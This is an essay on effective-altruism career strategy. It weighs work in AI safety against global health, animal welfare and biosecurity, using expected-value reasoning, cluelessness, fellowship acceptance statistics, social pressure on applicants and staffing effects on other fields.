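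Jobs can also differ widely even if their average chance of helping is 52%. Suppose half the available jobs have a 70% chance of helping and the other half a 34% chance. The average is still 52%, but the first group is worth 40 units and the second −32. Someone who can tell them apart does far more good by choosing an AI job from the first group than by switching to health. The details of the job-board dispute therefore matter, because a warning that steers applicants from sales to security could do more good than one that steers them away from AI altogether.

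### Complex cluelessness

The example assumes that anyone in Lisa's position can give a single probability that AI work helps. The philosopher Hilary Greaves questioned this kind of assumption in *Cluelessness* (2016), which distinguishes two ways of not knowing an action's long-run effects.

Johan's example of the milder kind is helping a child who has fallen off a skateboard and who then grows up to be a tyrant. Leaving the child on the ground could just as easily lead to a tyranny, and there is no particular reason to expect either outcome. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. She thinks such possibilities cancel out in expectation, so one can help the child without worrying about them.

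Complex cluelessness, the kind that troubled Johan, is harder to dismiss because there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects. Feedback training may have made AI easier to control, but it may also have sped up the race. Not knowing which effect is larger doesn't mean they cancel out. Greaves suggests that a rational person in such a case might have a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

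If the chance that the AI career helps is anywhere from 45% to 60%, its expected value is between −10 and 20. Health, at 3, is better at some of these probabilities and worse at others, so the calculation doesn't show which is better. But a range can still be enough to decide. If it ran from 52% to 60%, the AI career's expected value would be between 4 and 20, which is always higher than health's.

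Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *The Challenge of Unawareness for Impartial Altruist Action Guidance* (2025) that the ranges should usually be very wide. People can't list every important consequence of their actions, and they have only a vague understanding of many they can list. "AI takeover", for example, covers futures that might differ enormously in value. DiGiovanni sees no good reason to assume that the consequences nobody has thought of cancel out. He concludes that if all consequences for everyone count equally, they often give no reason to prefer one strategy to another.

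People make useful predictions without listing every possibility, and good forecasters do better than chance. But they have shown this on questions that are resolved within months or years, so their record is weak evidence about whether saving humanity makes the next million years better. It is more relevant to whether a particular security team will prevent thefts in the next two years, which is the sort of question a job applicant needs to answer.

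In the discussion of *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, Johan conceded to a reader named Jim that he was clueless about whether AI safety work would help or hurt, which is different from thinking it slightly more likely to help. If the possible gains and losses are equally large, a definite probability of helping just above one half is a reason to do the work, though an alternative may be better. Cluelessness gives no reason to work either on AI safety or against it. Johan said his cluelessness made him lean towards causes with more immediate effects. Jim thought that a longtermist would need evidence strong enough to withstand consequences nobody had imagined, and that quite possibly no cause had such evidence.

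Another reader applied a reversal test, asking why people shouldn't work to increase the risk of extinction if reducing it might be bad. With such large stakes on both sides, the reader thought it would be an extreme coincidence if doing nothing were best. This is a strong reply to someone who estimates the value of reducing the risk at exactly zero. It doesn't refute someone whose estimates range from very bad to very good, because that person has no ranking of the options and so isn't claiming that doing nothing is best. They may still refuse to increase the risk because they think killing people is wrong.

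Guillaume, the commenter who had pointed out that preventing extinction would be good for everyone now alive, found it more useful to ask separately whether an aim is good and whether a given project achieves it. He was less sure which AI safety projects reduced the risk, and suggested building up money and skills until people know more, provided this carries little risk of harm. Johan doubted that even this was safe, because training more alignment researchers, for example, could create a false sense of security if the problem turns out to be unsolvable.

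### Are other causes more robust?

In global health, good evidence supports Johan's preference for immediate effects. A 2018 Cochrane review of trials found that insecticide-treated nets reduced child deaths from all causes by about 17% compared with no nets. No trial can show that a year of alignment research reduced the chance of an AI takeover.

The long-run effects of saving lives are much less certain, and Greaves herself discussed them as a case of complex cluelessness. One uncertainty is how much saving lives increases the population. In a 2014 review for GiveWell, David Roodman concluded that where parents deliberately limit family size, saving a child leads to almost one fewer birth. In places such as Niger and Mali, where couples limited births much less, he thought saving a child more plausibly averted a third to a half of a birth. Saving 1,000 children there would then add roughly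 500 to 670 people. More people could mean more workers and ideas, or more pressure on schools, land and the climate.

The extra people would also eat animals. Suppose one extra person lives for 50 years and eats two farmed chickens a year, each living six weeks. That adds about 11.5 years of chicken life, which would outweigh the 50 human years only if a year of a chicken's suffering is more than four times as bad as a year of human life is good. If the country becomes richer and people eat ten times as many chickens, the threshold falls to about 0.4. Some effective altruists would accept a figure that high, but most people would not. Farmed fish could make the total worse. More people might also leave less habitat for wild animals, which would be good if most wild lives contain more suffering than happiness.

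People dispute the long-run effects of animal campaigns too. Better conditions on farms might ease consumers' consciences and so prolong the industry, or they might teach people to take animals seriously and so end it sooner.

Adding such effects to the earlier example makes the health career look much less reliable. Suppose that saving lives also has long-run effects of 20 units, which could be good or bad, and that the chance they are good is somewhere between 40% and 60%. They would add between −4 and 4 to the original 3 units, so the health career would be worth between −1 and 7. That range is still narrower than the AI career's −10 to 20, but it now includes the possibility of net harm.

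A fair comparison has to count the same effects for both careers. If all future effects count, cluelessness is a problem for bed nets as well as AI safety. If only people alive now and the next few generations count, preventing an AI catastrophe is as clearly good an aim as preventing malaria, and the number of lives at stake is still enormous. The evidence for health work is still stronger. Trials have shown that nets save lives, while someone taking an AI job has to judge from the employer's record and the details of the role whether it will reduce the danger.

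## Applicants for AI safety jobs: social pressure and poor personal fit

Someone who has found an AI job that would probably reduce AI risk still has to get it and do it well. Most applicants are not hired. Some critics suspect that many applied because people around them admire the work, and that they would have done more good in a job that suited them.

### From a course to a job

Newcomers often begin with a short course. BlueDot Impact, whose introductory reading Reardon criticised, taught 400 people in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and counts over 10,000 altogether. Its courses are free and take 25 to 40 hours. BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. At that rate, 10,000 graduates would fill 2,500 such roles, more than twice the 1,100 people McAleese counted in the whole AI safety field in 2025, so BlueDot must be counting many jobs outside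 the organisations on McAleese's list. In a July 2025 job advertisement, *Senior AI Governance Specialist*, it gave a slightly lower share, saying that around 1,000 of its 5,000 graduates were in high-impact jobs. Neither figure shows how many graduates would have found such jobs without the course.

The usual next step is a fellowship, a few months of supervised research. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, took 98 fellows and 57 mentors for ten weeks, according to its *Summer 2025*. A MATS staff member put the acceptance rate that summer at 4.3%, down from 33% three years earlier. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions (2026), hosted outside the programme's own website, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, about 600 reached the last stage, and about 120 (5.5% of applicants) received offers.

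Other fellowships are just as selective. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) reviewed what organisations had published about hiring and added some of her own unpublished research. She reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish a research fellowship in 2026.

MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. If every fellowship placed the same share, this year's fellows alone would more than double the field McAleese counted. Most programmes probably place a smaller share, as Zurek also suspects, and some people complete more than one fellowship. MATS's own figures may also overstate its success. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) describes an earlier survey in which 78% of respondents were working on alignment, but only 46% of alumni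 replied. The true share could have been anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents worked in the field, to 90%, if all of them did.

### What a rejection shows

A low acceptance rate is weak evidence of whether any one applicant is suited to the work. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 places, and 200 of them would do the work well. If the programme chooses carefully and gives 40 of the places to people from that group, it still rejects the other 160, along with 790 who would not have done well. A typical applicant's chance of being suited to the work was 20% before applying, and after a rejection it is 160 out of 950, or about 17%.

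A rejection from an easier programme is much stronger evidence of poor fit. If a course admits 90% of the people who would do well and 40% of everyone else, it rejects 20 of the 200 suited applicants and 480 of the 800 others, so a rejected applicant has only a 4% chance of being suited. Four rejections from programmes like the selective one would lower the chance to about 10%. The drop would be smaller if all four used the same test, because the later rejections would mostly repeat the first judgement.

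Real programmes probably choose applicants less accurately than the one in the example. The analysis of MATS compares what applicants submitted with how mentors later rated them. In three cohorts, the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how well those people then did. This understates the test's value, since mentors only rated people who had been admitted, most of whom had done fairly well on it. Still, it gives rejected applicants a good reason not to treat a coding score as conclusive evidence of how well they would have done.

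How far an applicant gets is more informative. A fifth of the people who reached MATS's last stage received an offer, nearly four times the overall rate, but mentors almost never chose anyone from the bottom tenth or so of that stage. Pivotal, another fellowship, similarly argues in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* that an applicant's own chance may be well above the published rate. The arithmetic is right, although Pivotal has an interest in attracting applicants.

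### Who is admired, paid and hired

*The career and the community* (2019), by Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, describes how social pressure can build up without anybody giving bad advice. Most of the people who give out money and career advice in effective altruism work at its organisations. They are older and well connected, believe in their work, and naturally encourage others to join them. Young members like these people and want to stay in their circle. Each organisation also wants as many applicants as it can get. The large number of applicants makes the jobs look like an obviously good choice, and the high rejection rate makes them prestigious.

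Ngo had felt the effect himself. When he was looking for a job, he was confident that getting into AI safety would be easy. He couldn't recall reading this in any 80,000 Hours article and had mostly picked it up from other students. He warned that many of his claims were unsubstantiated. He was also writing about jobs at effective altruist organisations in general, three years before MATS first held open applications.

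During the Covid-19 pandemic, an organiser of effective altruism events in San Francisco wrote that recent graduates often introduced themselves by explaining why they were or weren't working on AI. The organiser told students that it was fine not to work on AI and that they didn't need to justify their choice. In the comments, the organiser added that AI probably had enough people already, and admitted leaving this stronger opinion out of the post for fear of downvotes. Another commenter, who had college-age friends in the movement, wanted to learn more about biological and nuclear risks but mostly saw openings in AI.

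One commenter defended expecting people to explain why they don't work on AI safety, arguing that anyone who wants to do the most good should have a reason for passing up each of the best options, including AI safety. The commenter would accept having tried three kinds of AI safety research and been useless at all of them as a reason, but not being able to do a hundred times as much to make Malawi a developed country. Someone else had met people working on a dozen different problems, but had only just heard one of them justify their doubts about AI unprompted for the first time. This person also thought that unrequested career advice at conferences put people off.

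The defender is right that an altruist should seriously consider working on AI. But if only people who decide against AI safety work have to give reasons, someone who is unsure will find it easier to take it up, whether or not it suits them. These accounts come from people who chose to comment, and their experiences differ. They show that some people feel this pressure, but not how many careers it has changed.

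Funding also attracts people to AI safety. MATS offers fellows in its winter 2027 cohort a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing power, and free housing and food. As MacAskill pointed out, many of the areas he thinks neglected have almost no established way to enter them, so a student may choose AI because they can get funded training there.

Knowing the right people also helps applicants get hired. At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said they had too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, which left little room for hiring mistakes, so they relied most on recommendations from colleagues they trusted. Newcomers therefore have a reason beyond status to want to belong to their professional circle, since belonging improves their chances of a job.

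Some selection processes may also reward agreement. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, part of the same unsigned analysis, the programme tried to find people who were applying for the right reasons by scoring summer 2026 applicants partly on whether they ranked the risks of AI in an order close to a reference list. This could penalise applicants with unusual but well-argued views and favour those who had learned the expected order without thinking about it.

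80,000 Hours can reply that it has always told readers to test their fit, as Ngo acknowledged in 2019. That responds well to the charge that it sends unsuitable people into AI, but not to Ngo's argument. He thought that a community with a social bias towards certain jobs had to counteract it deliberately, because accurate articles would not be enough. His advice was also stricter than that of 80,000 Hours. He would encourage most people to move into AI safety only if they were fascinated by AI, AI safety, or hacking and building things, or thought they could become fascinated. That seems right for researchers, but too strict for an accountant whose work would let several researchers do more.

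### A health specialist considers AI

Personal fit matters most to someone who already does unusually good work elsewhere. Suppose a typical AI role is worth five typical health roles. A health specialist produces six times the typical output in her field, would be only typical in AI, and has a 20% chance of getting an AI job. Her expected value is

0.2 × 5 = 1 in AI, and 6 in health

Even if she were certain to get the AI job, she would produce only 5 there. However good her chances of getting the job, AI can be the better choice only if she would be at least 1.2 times as productive as a typical person in AI.

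The comparison of 1 with 6 assumes that she leaves health for good and achieves nothing if AI employers reject her, but she could probably go back. If she could apply without giving up any work, her expected value would be 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.8, only slightly below the 6 from staying in health. More realistically, suppose she has 20 working years left and spends one of them retraining and applying, producing nothing. If she gets an AI job, she keeps it for the other 19 years, and if not, she returns to health. The table shows the chance of success at which she should be indifferent between trying and staying in health.

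| Her output in AI, compared with a typical person's | Chance needed if she can't return to health | Chance needed if she can return after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No chance is enough | No chance is enough |
| 1.5 | 80% | 21% |
| 2 | 60% | 8% |
| 3 | 40% | 3.5% |
| 6 | 20% | 1.3% |

If she would be twice as good as a typical person in AI, an 8% chance of getting the job is enough to justify the year. How well she would do the job therefore matters more than how likely she is to get it. Published acceptance rates, however, only help her estimate her chance of getting it.

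The answer in this example also depends on how valuable AI work is. If a typical AI role were worth 100 health roles, as some of 80,000 Hours' figures suggest, a 20% chance of getting one would be worth 20 health roles, and she should apply even if she could never go back. If she couldn't go back, the two choices would be equally good if an AI role were worth 30 health roles. Poor fit is therefore a weak objection for someone who accepts the largest estimates of AI's importance, provided she would do the job at least as well as a typical hire.

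But as with Ana and Ben, how much she adds depends on who else would take the job. If the employer's second choice would be 96% as good as she is, hiring her adds only 4 of the 100 units, while her leaving health would lose 5 even if a typical worker replaced her there. Some jobs get hundreds of applicants, so a second choice that good is quite possible. But Zurek found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that the next applicant in line is sometimes not good enough. A specialist could reasonably ask an employer how good the second choice for the role she wants is likely to be.

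She could also look for AI work that uses what she already knows. Someone who has run vaccination programmes might be well above average at preparing for an AI-assisted pandemic, and even a modest advantage of that kind would change the answer.

### Training for research

Few training programmes are designed for people like her. In 2025, one critic counted over 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety and knew of only three for people who did not want to do research. None of the three accepted more than 2% of applicants. Yet leaders in Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey expected leadership and strategy to be the most valuable skills to recruit, with policy and media expertise also near the top.

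The leaders were answering for effective altruism as a whole, and Zurek is unsure how far their answer applies to AI safety. Her review supports part of the complaint. She reports that organisations struggle to find heads of operations, that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work as grantmakers in AI safety, and that very few programmes train people in AI security. She also argues that the field, unlike most companies and governments, rewards researchers more than the people who lead organisations.

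But the shortage outside research is of suitable applicants. Zurek has heard that many general jobs attract hundreds of people, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. The hiring managers MATS interviewed described a similar problem in research, with many junior candidates but few people able to supervise them. They also expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years. A recent graduate who keeps failing to get research fellowships may do no better applying for operations jobs, because those employers want experience too.

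The critic thought that the emphasis on research also distorts hiring for other jobs. A fellowship shows employers that someone is committed to the cause, so former researchers have an advantage even for jobs in management or advocacy. Someone who had done a lot of hiring disagreed, and would pick a former MATS fellow over an experienced manager with a business degree, because a researcher can learn to manage people but the manager can't learn enough about the technical work to set priorities. This is a good argument for choosing researchers to lead research teams, but a much weaker one for choosing them for lobbying or finance, where technical judgement matters less.

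Former fellows' answers suggest the credential matters. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 people said the programme had given them better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. The respondents were volunteers and probably more successful than average. Still, three of the four most common benefits would help in many jobs outside research, and people who can't get into a research fellowship have few other ways to get them.

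Programmes have begun to respond. For autumn 2026, MATS (2026) added a track for people who want to found organisations or help the field grow. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* includes plans to support careers outside research and policy, and Constellation, an AI safety centre in Berkeley, has started a three-month residency for generalists. These changes are too recent to judge by what participants go on to do.

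80,000 Hours correctly replies that AI work needs many kinds of skill, but people with those skills can still struggle to get hired. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* is a first-person account by someone who spent ten years as a school principal in Abu Dhabi and took about a year to move into a full-time AI safety job. It shows that such a move is possible, but not how often people try and fail. The organisers of a 2026 panel, *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, wanted to encourage applicants, but admitted that the way in was largely informal and depended mostly on referrals and familiarity with the field.

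### The cost of trying

Defenders of the advice also say that applicants lose little if they are rejected, because they learn things they can use elsewhere. This is often true for students. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending about 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS. General questions took four hours, and yeedrag recommended reusing those answers for other fellowships. Applications to particular mentors took 13 hours, a coding test two and a work test three. Programming and clear writing are also useful in almost any career.

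If each of the 2,200 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 had spent four hours on the first stage, and each of the 600 finalists another 18, they would have spent 19,600 hours applying for 120 places. That is about 163 hours per place, or four weeks of full-time work to fill a fellowship that lasts about ten weeks. Most of those hours come from people who might otherwise have been doing something useful, so an adviser who sends a programme another hundred similar applicants adds to the time lost.

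Many people also apply more than once. MATS encourages this and says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times. Returning applicants do better than new ones, according to the analysis of MATS admissions, mainly because more of them get past the early stages. They may have improved, or the weaker candidates may have given up. Repeated rejection is also emotionally hard, as a commenter on Pivotal's post pointed out. A student who had completed a highly selective fellowship before university described applying unsuccessfully to one programme after another for the next six months.

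The reply is weakest for people in mid-career. In interviews published in 2026, 18 professionals with an average of about 15 years' experience described their attempts to enter AI safety. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs, and seven had come to feel they couldn't keep trying. One had gone through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The interviewers found most of these people through an earlier article about problems in AI safety hiring, so frustrated applicants are probably overrepresented, but the losses they described are plausible. A lawyer who quits and spends a year on failed applications keeps their skills but loses a year of income and legal work. Applying while still employed, as some of the 18 did, avoids most of that loss.

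Better rejection letters would help people decide when to stop applying. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* collected examples in 2026 and recommended that every organisation at least direct people to other openings and ways to improve. Zurek suggests telling applicants when they met the standard but there was no room. In the example of 1,000 applicants, 160 of the 950 people rejected would have done the work well. If the programme could identify even half of them, 80 people would have a good reason to apply again, and the others would learn more from their rejection than they do now.

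## Staffing in animal welfare, global health and biosecurity: is AI drawing people away?

Some of the people who apply for AI safety jobs would otherwise have worked for an animal charity, a health funder or a group that prepares for pandemics. Critics fear that these employers are losing staff they can't spare to AI safety. Nobody seems to have published data on people moving from any of the three fields into AI, so the evidence for a drain is indirect.

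### What would show a drain

If AI were drawing people away, more staff would leave for AI jobs than before. Employers would take longer to fill vacancies or have to advertise them again, and fewer good candidates would apply. All of this could also happen for other reasons, so one needs to compare it with what would have happened anyway.

Suppose animal charities took ten weeks to fill a policy job in 2024 and fourteen in 2026. AI organisations also hire policy staff, so competition from them might be the cause. But if jobs that AI organisations don't compete for, such as undercover farm investigator, took ten weeks to fill in 2024 and twelve in 2026, then about half of the increase for policy jobs probably has some other cause.

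People who never join a field are harder to count than staff who leave it. Suppose 100 people join a field each year and 20 leave. If only 60 join because more students choose AI, the field's yearly growth halves, from 80 people to 40, although employers lose no more staff than usual. To detect this, someone would have to ask people entering AI safety what they would have done otherwise. Training programmes such as MATS and BlueDot could easily add that question to their application forms.

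The 2024 EA Survey provides the closest thing to a count of staff in each field. A fundraiser for animal charities later posted figures for about 630 respondents who worked at effective altruist organisations or directly on a cause. Of these, 266 worked on AI risks, 119 on global health, 115 on animal welfare and 87 on biosecurity. Many named more than one cause. A count from a single year can't show whether the 266 had left another field, turned one down or never considered one.

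### Animal charities

Animal welfare has the best hiring data, though much of it predates the AI boom. *Effective animal advocacy bottlenecks surveys* (Harris, 2021) reported two surveys by Animal Advocacy Careers. Leaders at 39 of the 56 charities it contacted replied, as did 16 researchers, grantmakers and others who support the movement. Both groups rated lack of funding a key limit on their work, and lack of capable applicants almost as limiting. The charities had the most trouble hiring senior leaders, fundraisers, and policy or legal staff.

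A charity that can't find a policy director today may therefore have the same problem it had before ChatGPT was released. The problem was also worst where competition from AI employers is unlikely to explain it. Charities working mainly in Asia rated the difficulty of hiring at 3.6 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.6 elsewhere, and the difficulty of keeping staff at 3.2, compared with 2.0. Harris acknowledged that respondents may have exaggerated the talent shortage because the organisation surveying them was called Animal Advocacy Careers.

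Later surveys don't show that applicants became scarce. In Rethink Priorities' *2022 Effective Animal Advocacy Forum survey*, 11 of 25 people said their organisation sometimes found it hard to get outstanding candidates. In its *Animal Advocacy Strategy Forum 2023 summary*, 21 of 35 thought they could hire some or many outstanding candidates if they chose to, while 23 said cost was often or always a practical limit. The questions and respondents differed, so the two surveys can't be compared to show a trend, but they suggest that funding was at least as big a problem as finding candidates.

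The number of jobs has hardly changed either. *Five years of Animal Advocacy Careers* (2024) reports that the group's job board had listed about 600 to 700 non-profit jobs a year since 2021. It attributes the lack of growth to tight funding, especially after FTX collapsed, and to the small number of effective organisations. It also mentions practical obstacles; for example, many countries lack the egg standards that cage-free campaigns require. If the number of jobs is flat and more people want them, work on AI could draw away many applicants without leaving any posts unfilled.

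A 2025 exchange shows why employers and applicants describe the same market so differently. A jobseeker accused Animal Advocacy Careers of exaggerating the scarcity of talent. She knew two other people with supposedly scarce skills and experience at effective altruist organisations who were still looking for work. An employee replied that charities had advertised about 18% of high-impact jobs more than once between 2021 and 2024, compared with 2.5% of the rest. About 380 of the 3,000 jobs were high-impact, so fewer than 70 jobs in each group were advertised more than once.

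The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the group judged whether a job was high-impact partly by whether it needed skills that employers struggle to find. The group had no figure for 2025 yet, though the employee didn't expect a drastic change. She also agreed that the movement had more talented people than a few years earlier and too few high-impact roles for them, which is the opposite of what a general drain would produce.

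Losing a few senior people could still do serious damage. The same employee guessed that an additional good candidate made a significant difference for fewer than 20 non-profit jobs a year, or perhaps 50. If AI work drew away the best candidate for five of them, applicant numbers would hardly change, but animal charities would lose up to a quarter of their most valuable hires. AI organisations want similar people, since *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a shortage of senior talent there too.

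Some animal advocates encourage moves into AI safety. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* lists this among the reasonable responses for people in the field, alongside trying to make AI go well for animals. According to *The state of the AIxAnimals field*, many people who work on AI safety care deeply about animals, while the animal movement has almost no technical talent. Without AI risk, some of these AI safety workers might have worked for animal charities, but charities with few technical jobs would probably not have employed many of the programmers.

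People also leave for reasons unrelated to AI. Faunalytics' *Why Did You Quit?* cites earlier research in which advocates most often named problems with leadership as a contributing factor (39.7%). AI tools may themselves be eliminating entry-level jobs. The head of a network for people working against factory farming warned that small charities could use AI for drafting and analysis and hire fewer juniors. Fewer newcomers would then join even if no adviser had recommended AI safety, and a few years later charities would lack experienced managers.

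### Can charities replace the people who leave?

Animal charities can replace some staff easily. *Talent, value alignment, and scaling the animal movement*, by someone with 20 years' experience in training staff, describes strong competition for general, operations and research jobs, but gaps in policy, technical work and some countries. The author expects people committed to the cause to accept lower pay, stay when funding falls and put up with emotionally hard work, and calls this an empirical tendency but gives no data. The tendency is plausible, and it would make committed staff costly to replace with people who want the market rate.

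Suppose a charity has eight employees who each earn $52,000, and equally skilled outsiders would want $78,000. Replacing one employee would add $26,000, or about 6%, to the payroll, while replacing all eight would add 50%. Most animal charities are about this size or smaller. Faunalytics' *Mapping Global Animal Advocacy Spending* summarises a survey of 211 organisations that help farmed animals, 65% of which had fewer than ten full-time staff.

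Outsiders also need time to learn about the field. Harris found that charities in richer countries estimated the direct cost of hiring someone at $2,548 on average, but cites research suggesting that a new employee's adjustment costs at least twice that, which would bring the total to $7,600 or more. That is affordable for most vacancies, but it doesn't include the loss if a departing director takes ten years of contacts with supermarkets or ministers.

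The most useful estimate of replaceability comes from outside animal welfare. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, leaders estimated how much money would compensate their organisation for losing its first-choice candidate and hiring the second, or for leaving the job empty. The averages were:

| | Hiring the second choice | Leaving the job empty |
|---|---|---|
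| Junior job | $88,737 | $272,222 |
| Senior job | $455,278 | $1,450,000 |

At both levels, by these estimates, hiring the second choice instead of the first loses about a third as much value as leaving the job empty. Some of the leaders found the questions confusing, though. An animal charity looking for a lobbyist in Indonesia may also have no second candidate.

The loss also depends on how many people leave at once. A charity that loses a policy officer can hire the next-best person. If ten charities lose theirs in the same year, they will compete for the same few replacements, and some will hire their fifth choice or nobody. An adviser who prompts ten departures therefore does much more than ten times the harm of a single departure, even if each person who leaves is right that her departure on its own would do little harm.

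### Global health after the aid cuts

GiveWell is the clearest example of a health employer that recruits outside effective altruism. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Recruiter, Research*, lists economists, doctors, management consultants and primate biologists among its successful researchers. GiveWell offers senior research jobs to fewer than one applicant in a thousand, and it wants its new recruiters to find out whether it is very selective or is losing good candidates during hiring.

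The advertisement attributes the difficulty to the lack of an obvious place to find such people, not to AI. Still, GiveWell wants people with strong quantitative skills and good judgement, which AI safety funders also value. Losing applicants to AI would barely change the offer rate. If a random 100 of every 1,000 applicants went into AI instead, GiveWell would make one offer per 900 applicants rather than one per 1,000, assuming it still found somebody suitable. But it would have a one-in-ten chance of losing its first choice, and a higher chance if the strongest applicants were the most likely to choose AI.

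GiveWell is nevertheless growing. It passed 100 employees in early 2026 and raised its hiring goals for operations and outreach. In March it announced that it was looking for three senior recruiters (GiveWell 2026). If AI is drawing people away, it could be slowing this growth, but it has not stopped it.

Ambitious Impact (formerly Charity Entrepreneurship), which trains people to found charities, could be more likely to lose people to AI work. Its programme produced Animal Advocacy Careers in 2019. Someone able to start a charity might instead start an AI safety organisation, and MATS now has a track for founders. There seem to be no public figures on whether Ambitious Impact has lost candidates this way.

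Cuts to foreign aid make it difficult to compare staffing before and after 2025. The United States froze most of its aid in January 2025, two months before 80,000 Hours announced its focus on AI, and later closed its aid agency, USAID. Thousands of experienced people lost their jobs. Many of them could apply to health charities, so applicant pools may have improved even if AI was drawing other people away.

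Researchers at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated in 2025 that international aid for health had fallen by 21% in a year, to about $39 billion. If returns are logarithmic, each remaining dollar would do about 27% more good than before (1 divided by 0.79). The value of another worker could rise or fall. A nurse can do less in a clinic that has run out of drugs, and a newcomer adds little if an experienced former USAID employee would otherwise take the job. But somebody who helps decide where scarce money goes becomes more valuable.

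GiveWell's growth adds to this effect. GiveWell directed more than $400 million in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. With 100 employees, that is a rise from about $4 million to $10 million per person. If a good researcher makes their share of the grants 5% more effective, that is worth $500,000 in extra grants instead of $200,000. So the cuts probably made the typical person willing to work in global health less valuable, but the rare person GiveWell would hire more valuable. Losing even a few such people to AI would now do more harm than in 2024.

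### Biosecurity

In biosecurity it is harder to say who has left. A virologist who takes a job in AI has left the field if she studies the inner workings of language models, but not if she tests whether AI models could help somebody make a pathogen, even if an AI company pays her. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, looks for new pathogens in wastewater and has also tested AI models on difficult questions about virology experiments. In 2025 it and its partners reported that an OpenAI model had outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the test.

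Suppose 20 people work on detecting outbreaks and improving protective equipment. Four leave to do general AI alignment research, and six start studying biological threats that AI makes worse. Counting new jobs with "AI" in the title would give ten departures. That is the right number for detection and equipment, but biosecurity as a whole has lost only four people. If AI is making engineered pandemics much more likely, the six may be doing more for biosecurity than before. But an engineered pandemic, like a natural one, would still require masks and early detection.

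Movement between tasks within biosecurity therefore deserves as much attention as movement out of the field. The EA Survey can't measure either, because a person who studies AI-enabled pathogens could select both AI and biosecurity. Nobody seems to track how many biosecurity staff work on each task over time.

### Pay, money and the number of jobs

People might move to AI even if nobody advised them to, because AI jobs pay better and there is more money to create them. The figures below come from different years and different kinds of employer, so they show only rough differences. No comparable figures seem to exist for biosecurity.

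| | Pay | Annual funding or spending | Jobs or staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Around $1 million to start at some companies, including equity | About $1.85 billion expected from the main funders in 2026 | About 1,100 people in 2025 |
| Charities for farmed animals | $52,039 on average in richer countries, in the survey Harris reported | $259.6 million across 211 organisations | 600 to 700 jobs advertised a year |
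| GiveWell | $136,000 to $149,600 for a senior recruiter | Over $400 million directed in 2025, perhaps $1 billion in 2026 | Just over 100 employees |

Animal charities pay much less than the other employers. A GiveWell recruiter earns more than two and a half times the average animal charity salary in the table, so an experienced animal advocate could get a large raise without moving into AI. One commenter on the fundraiser's post suspected that people treat animal advocacy as a phase, then move to fields with more resources that can offer senior jobs. This was a guess, but it is consistent with the flat number of vacancies.

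The timing and direction of moves could help show whether pay or career advice is the main reason people leave. If 80,000 Hours' decision were the main cause, departures should have risen soon after March 2025, especially among its readers. If pay were the main cause, people would go mostly to the highest-paying employers, and those who had never read 80,000 Hours would move too. If pay matters more, restoring career advice on animals would help charities less than grants that let them raise salaries.

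### Could the gains make up for the loss?

Defenders of the AI focus can reply that a move may do more good overall even if it harms one field. Suppose an animal charity's policy officer does 9 units of good a year and her replacement would do 6, in line with the ratio in the leaders' survey. If the replacement would otherwise have done nothing comparable, animals lose 3 units a year, so the officer needs to add more than 3 in AI for her move to be worthwhile. If the charity can't fill the post, she needs to add more than 9.

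Someone who thinks AI work is a hundred times as valuable will expect her to pass either test, unless another applicant would have done the AI job almost as well. This is a good reply to the claim that losing staff to AI is bad in itself. But it doesn't help the animals, and it won't persuade someone who gives them more moral weight.

Money from AI could also make up for lost staff. *Input needed AI animal advocacy* predicts that even a small fraction of the donations from Anthropic's employees could multiply the animal movement's capacity several times. This is possible because employees could hold very valuable shares, but the donations are still only a forecast.

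Grantmakers and researchers in the earlier survey estimated that a good but not outstanding candidate for animal charities would do equal good by taking another job and donating $28,200 a year. That is less than 3% of the starting pay MacAskill described at some AI companies. The figure is rough, since estimates ranged from $100 to $90,000, and it may not apply to stronger candidates. Charity leaders asked about an excellent candidate with ten years' experience preferred the candidate to a donation worth half the salary.

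Most people who enter AI safety earn far less than $1 million, and those who give may not give to animals. According to the fundraiser, about 7% of the movement's money goes to animal advocacy, far less than its members and leaders said they wanted. At that rate, a donor would have to give about $400,000 a year for $28,200 to reach animals.

New money would also increase the need for experienced people. *Input needed AI animal advocacy* expects the movement's main constraint to become its ability to turn donations into programmes that help animals. Charities would then need more senior managers and policy staff, whom they already found hardest to hire in 2020. Both groups in the survey Harris reported often suggested headhunting and training for existing staff. New donors could pay for both, and for higher salaries. But a charity that lost its likely next director to AI this year would still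 have to find or train a replacement before it could spend much more.

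## Bed nets, factory farming and pathogens: does transformative AI make other work pointless?

If AI will soon solve the problems that charities in other fields work on, or kill everyone, those charities have less need to replace the people they lose. In July 2025, Hayley Clatterbuck and a co-author at Rethink Priorities examined the idea that AI makes other work almost useless. They had often heard it at a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area, including from people in other fields who had begun to doubt their own projects. The idea is stronger than the claim that AI is the most important cause, because it implies that a malaria programme that looks excellent today will achieve very little.

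### Three arguments for giving up other work

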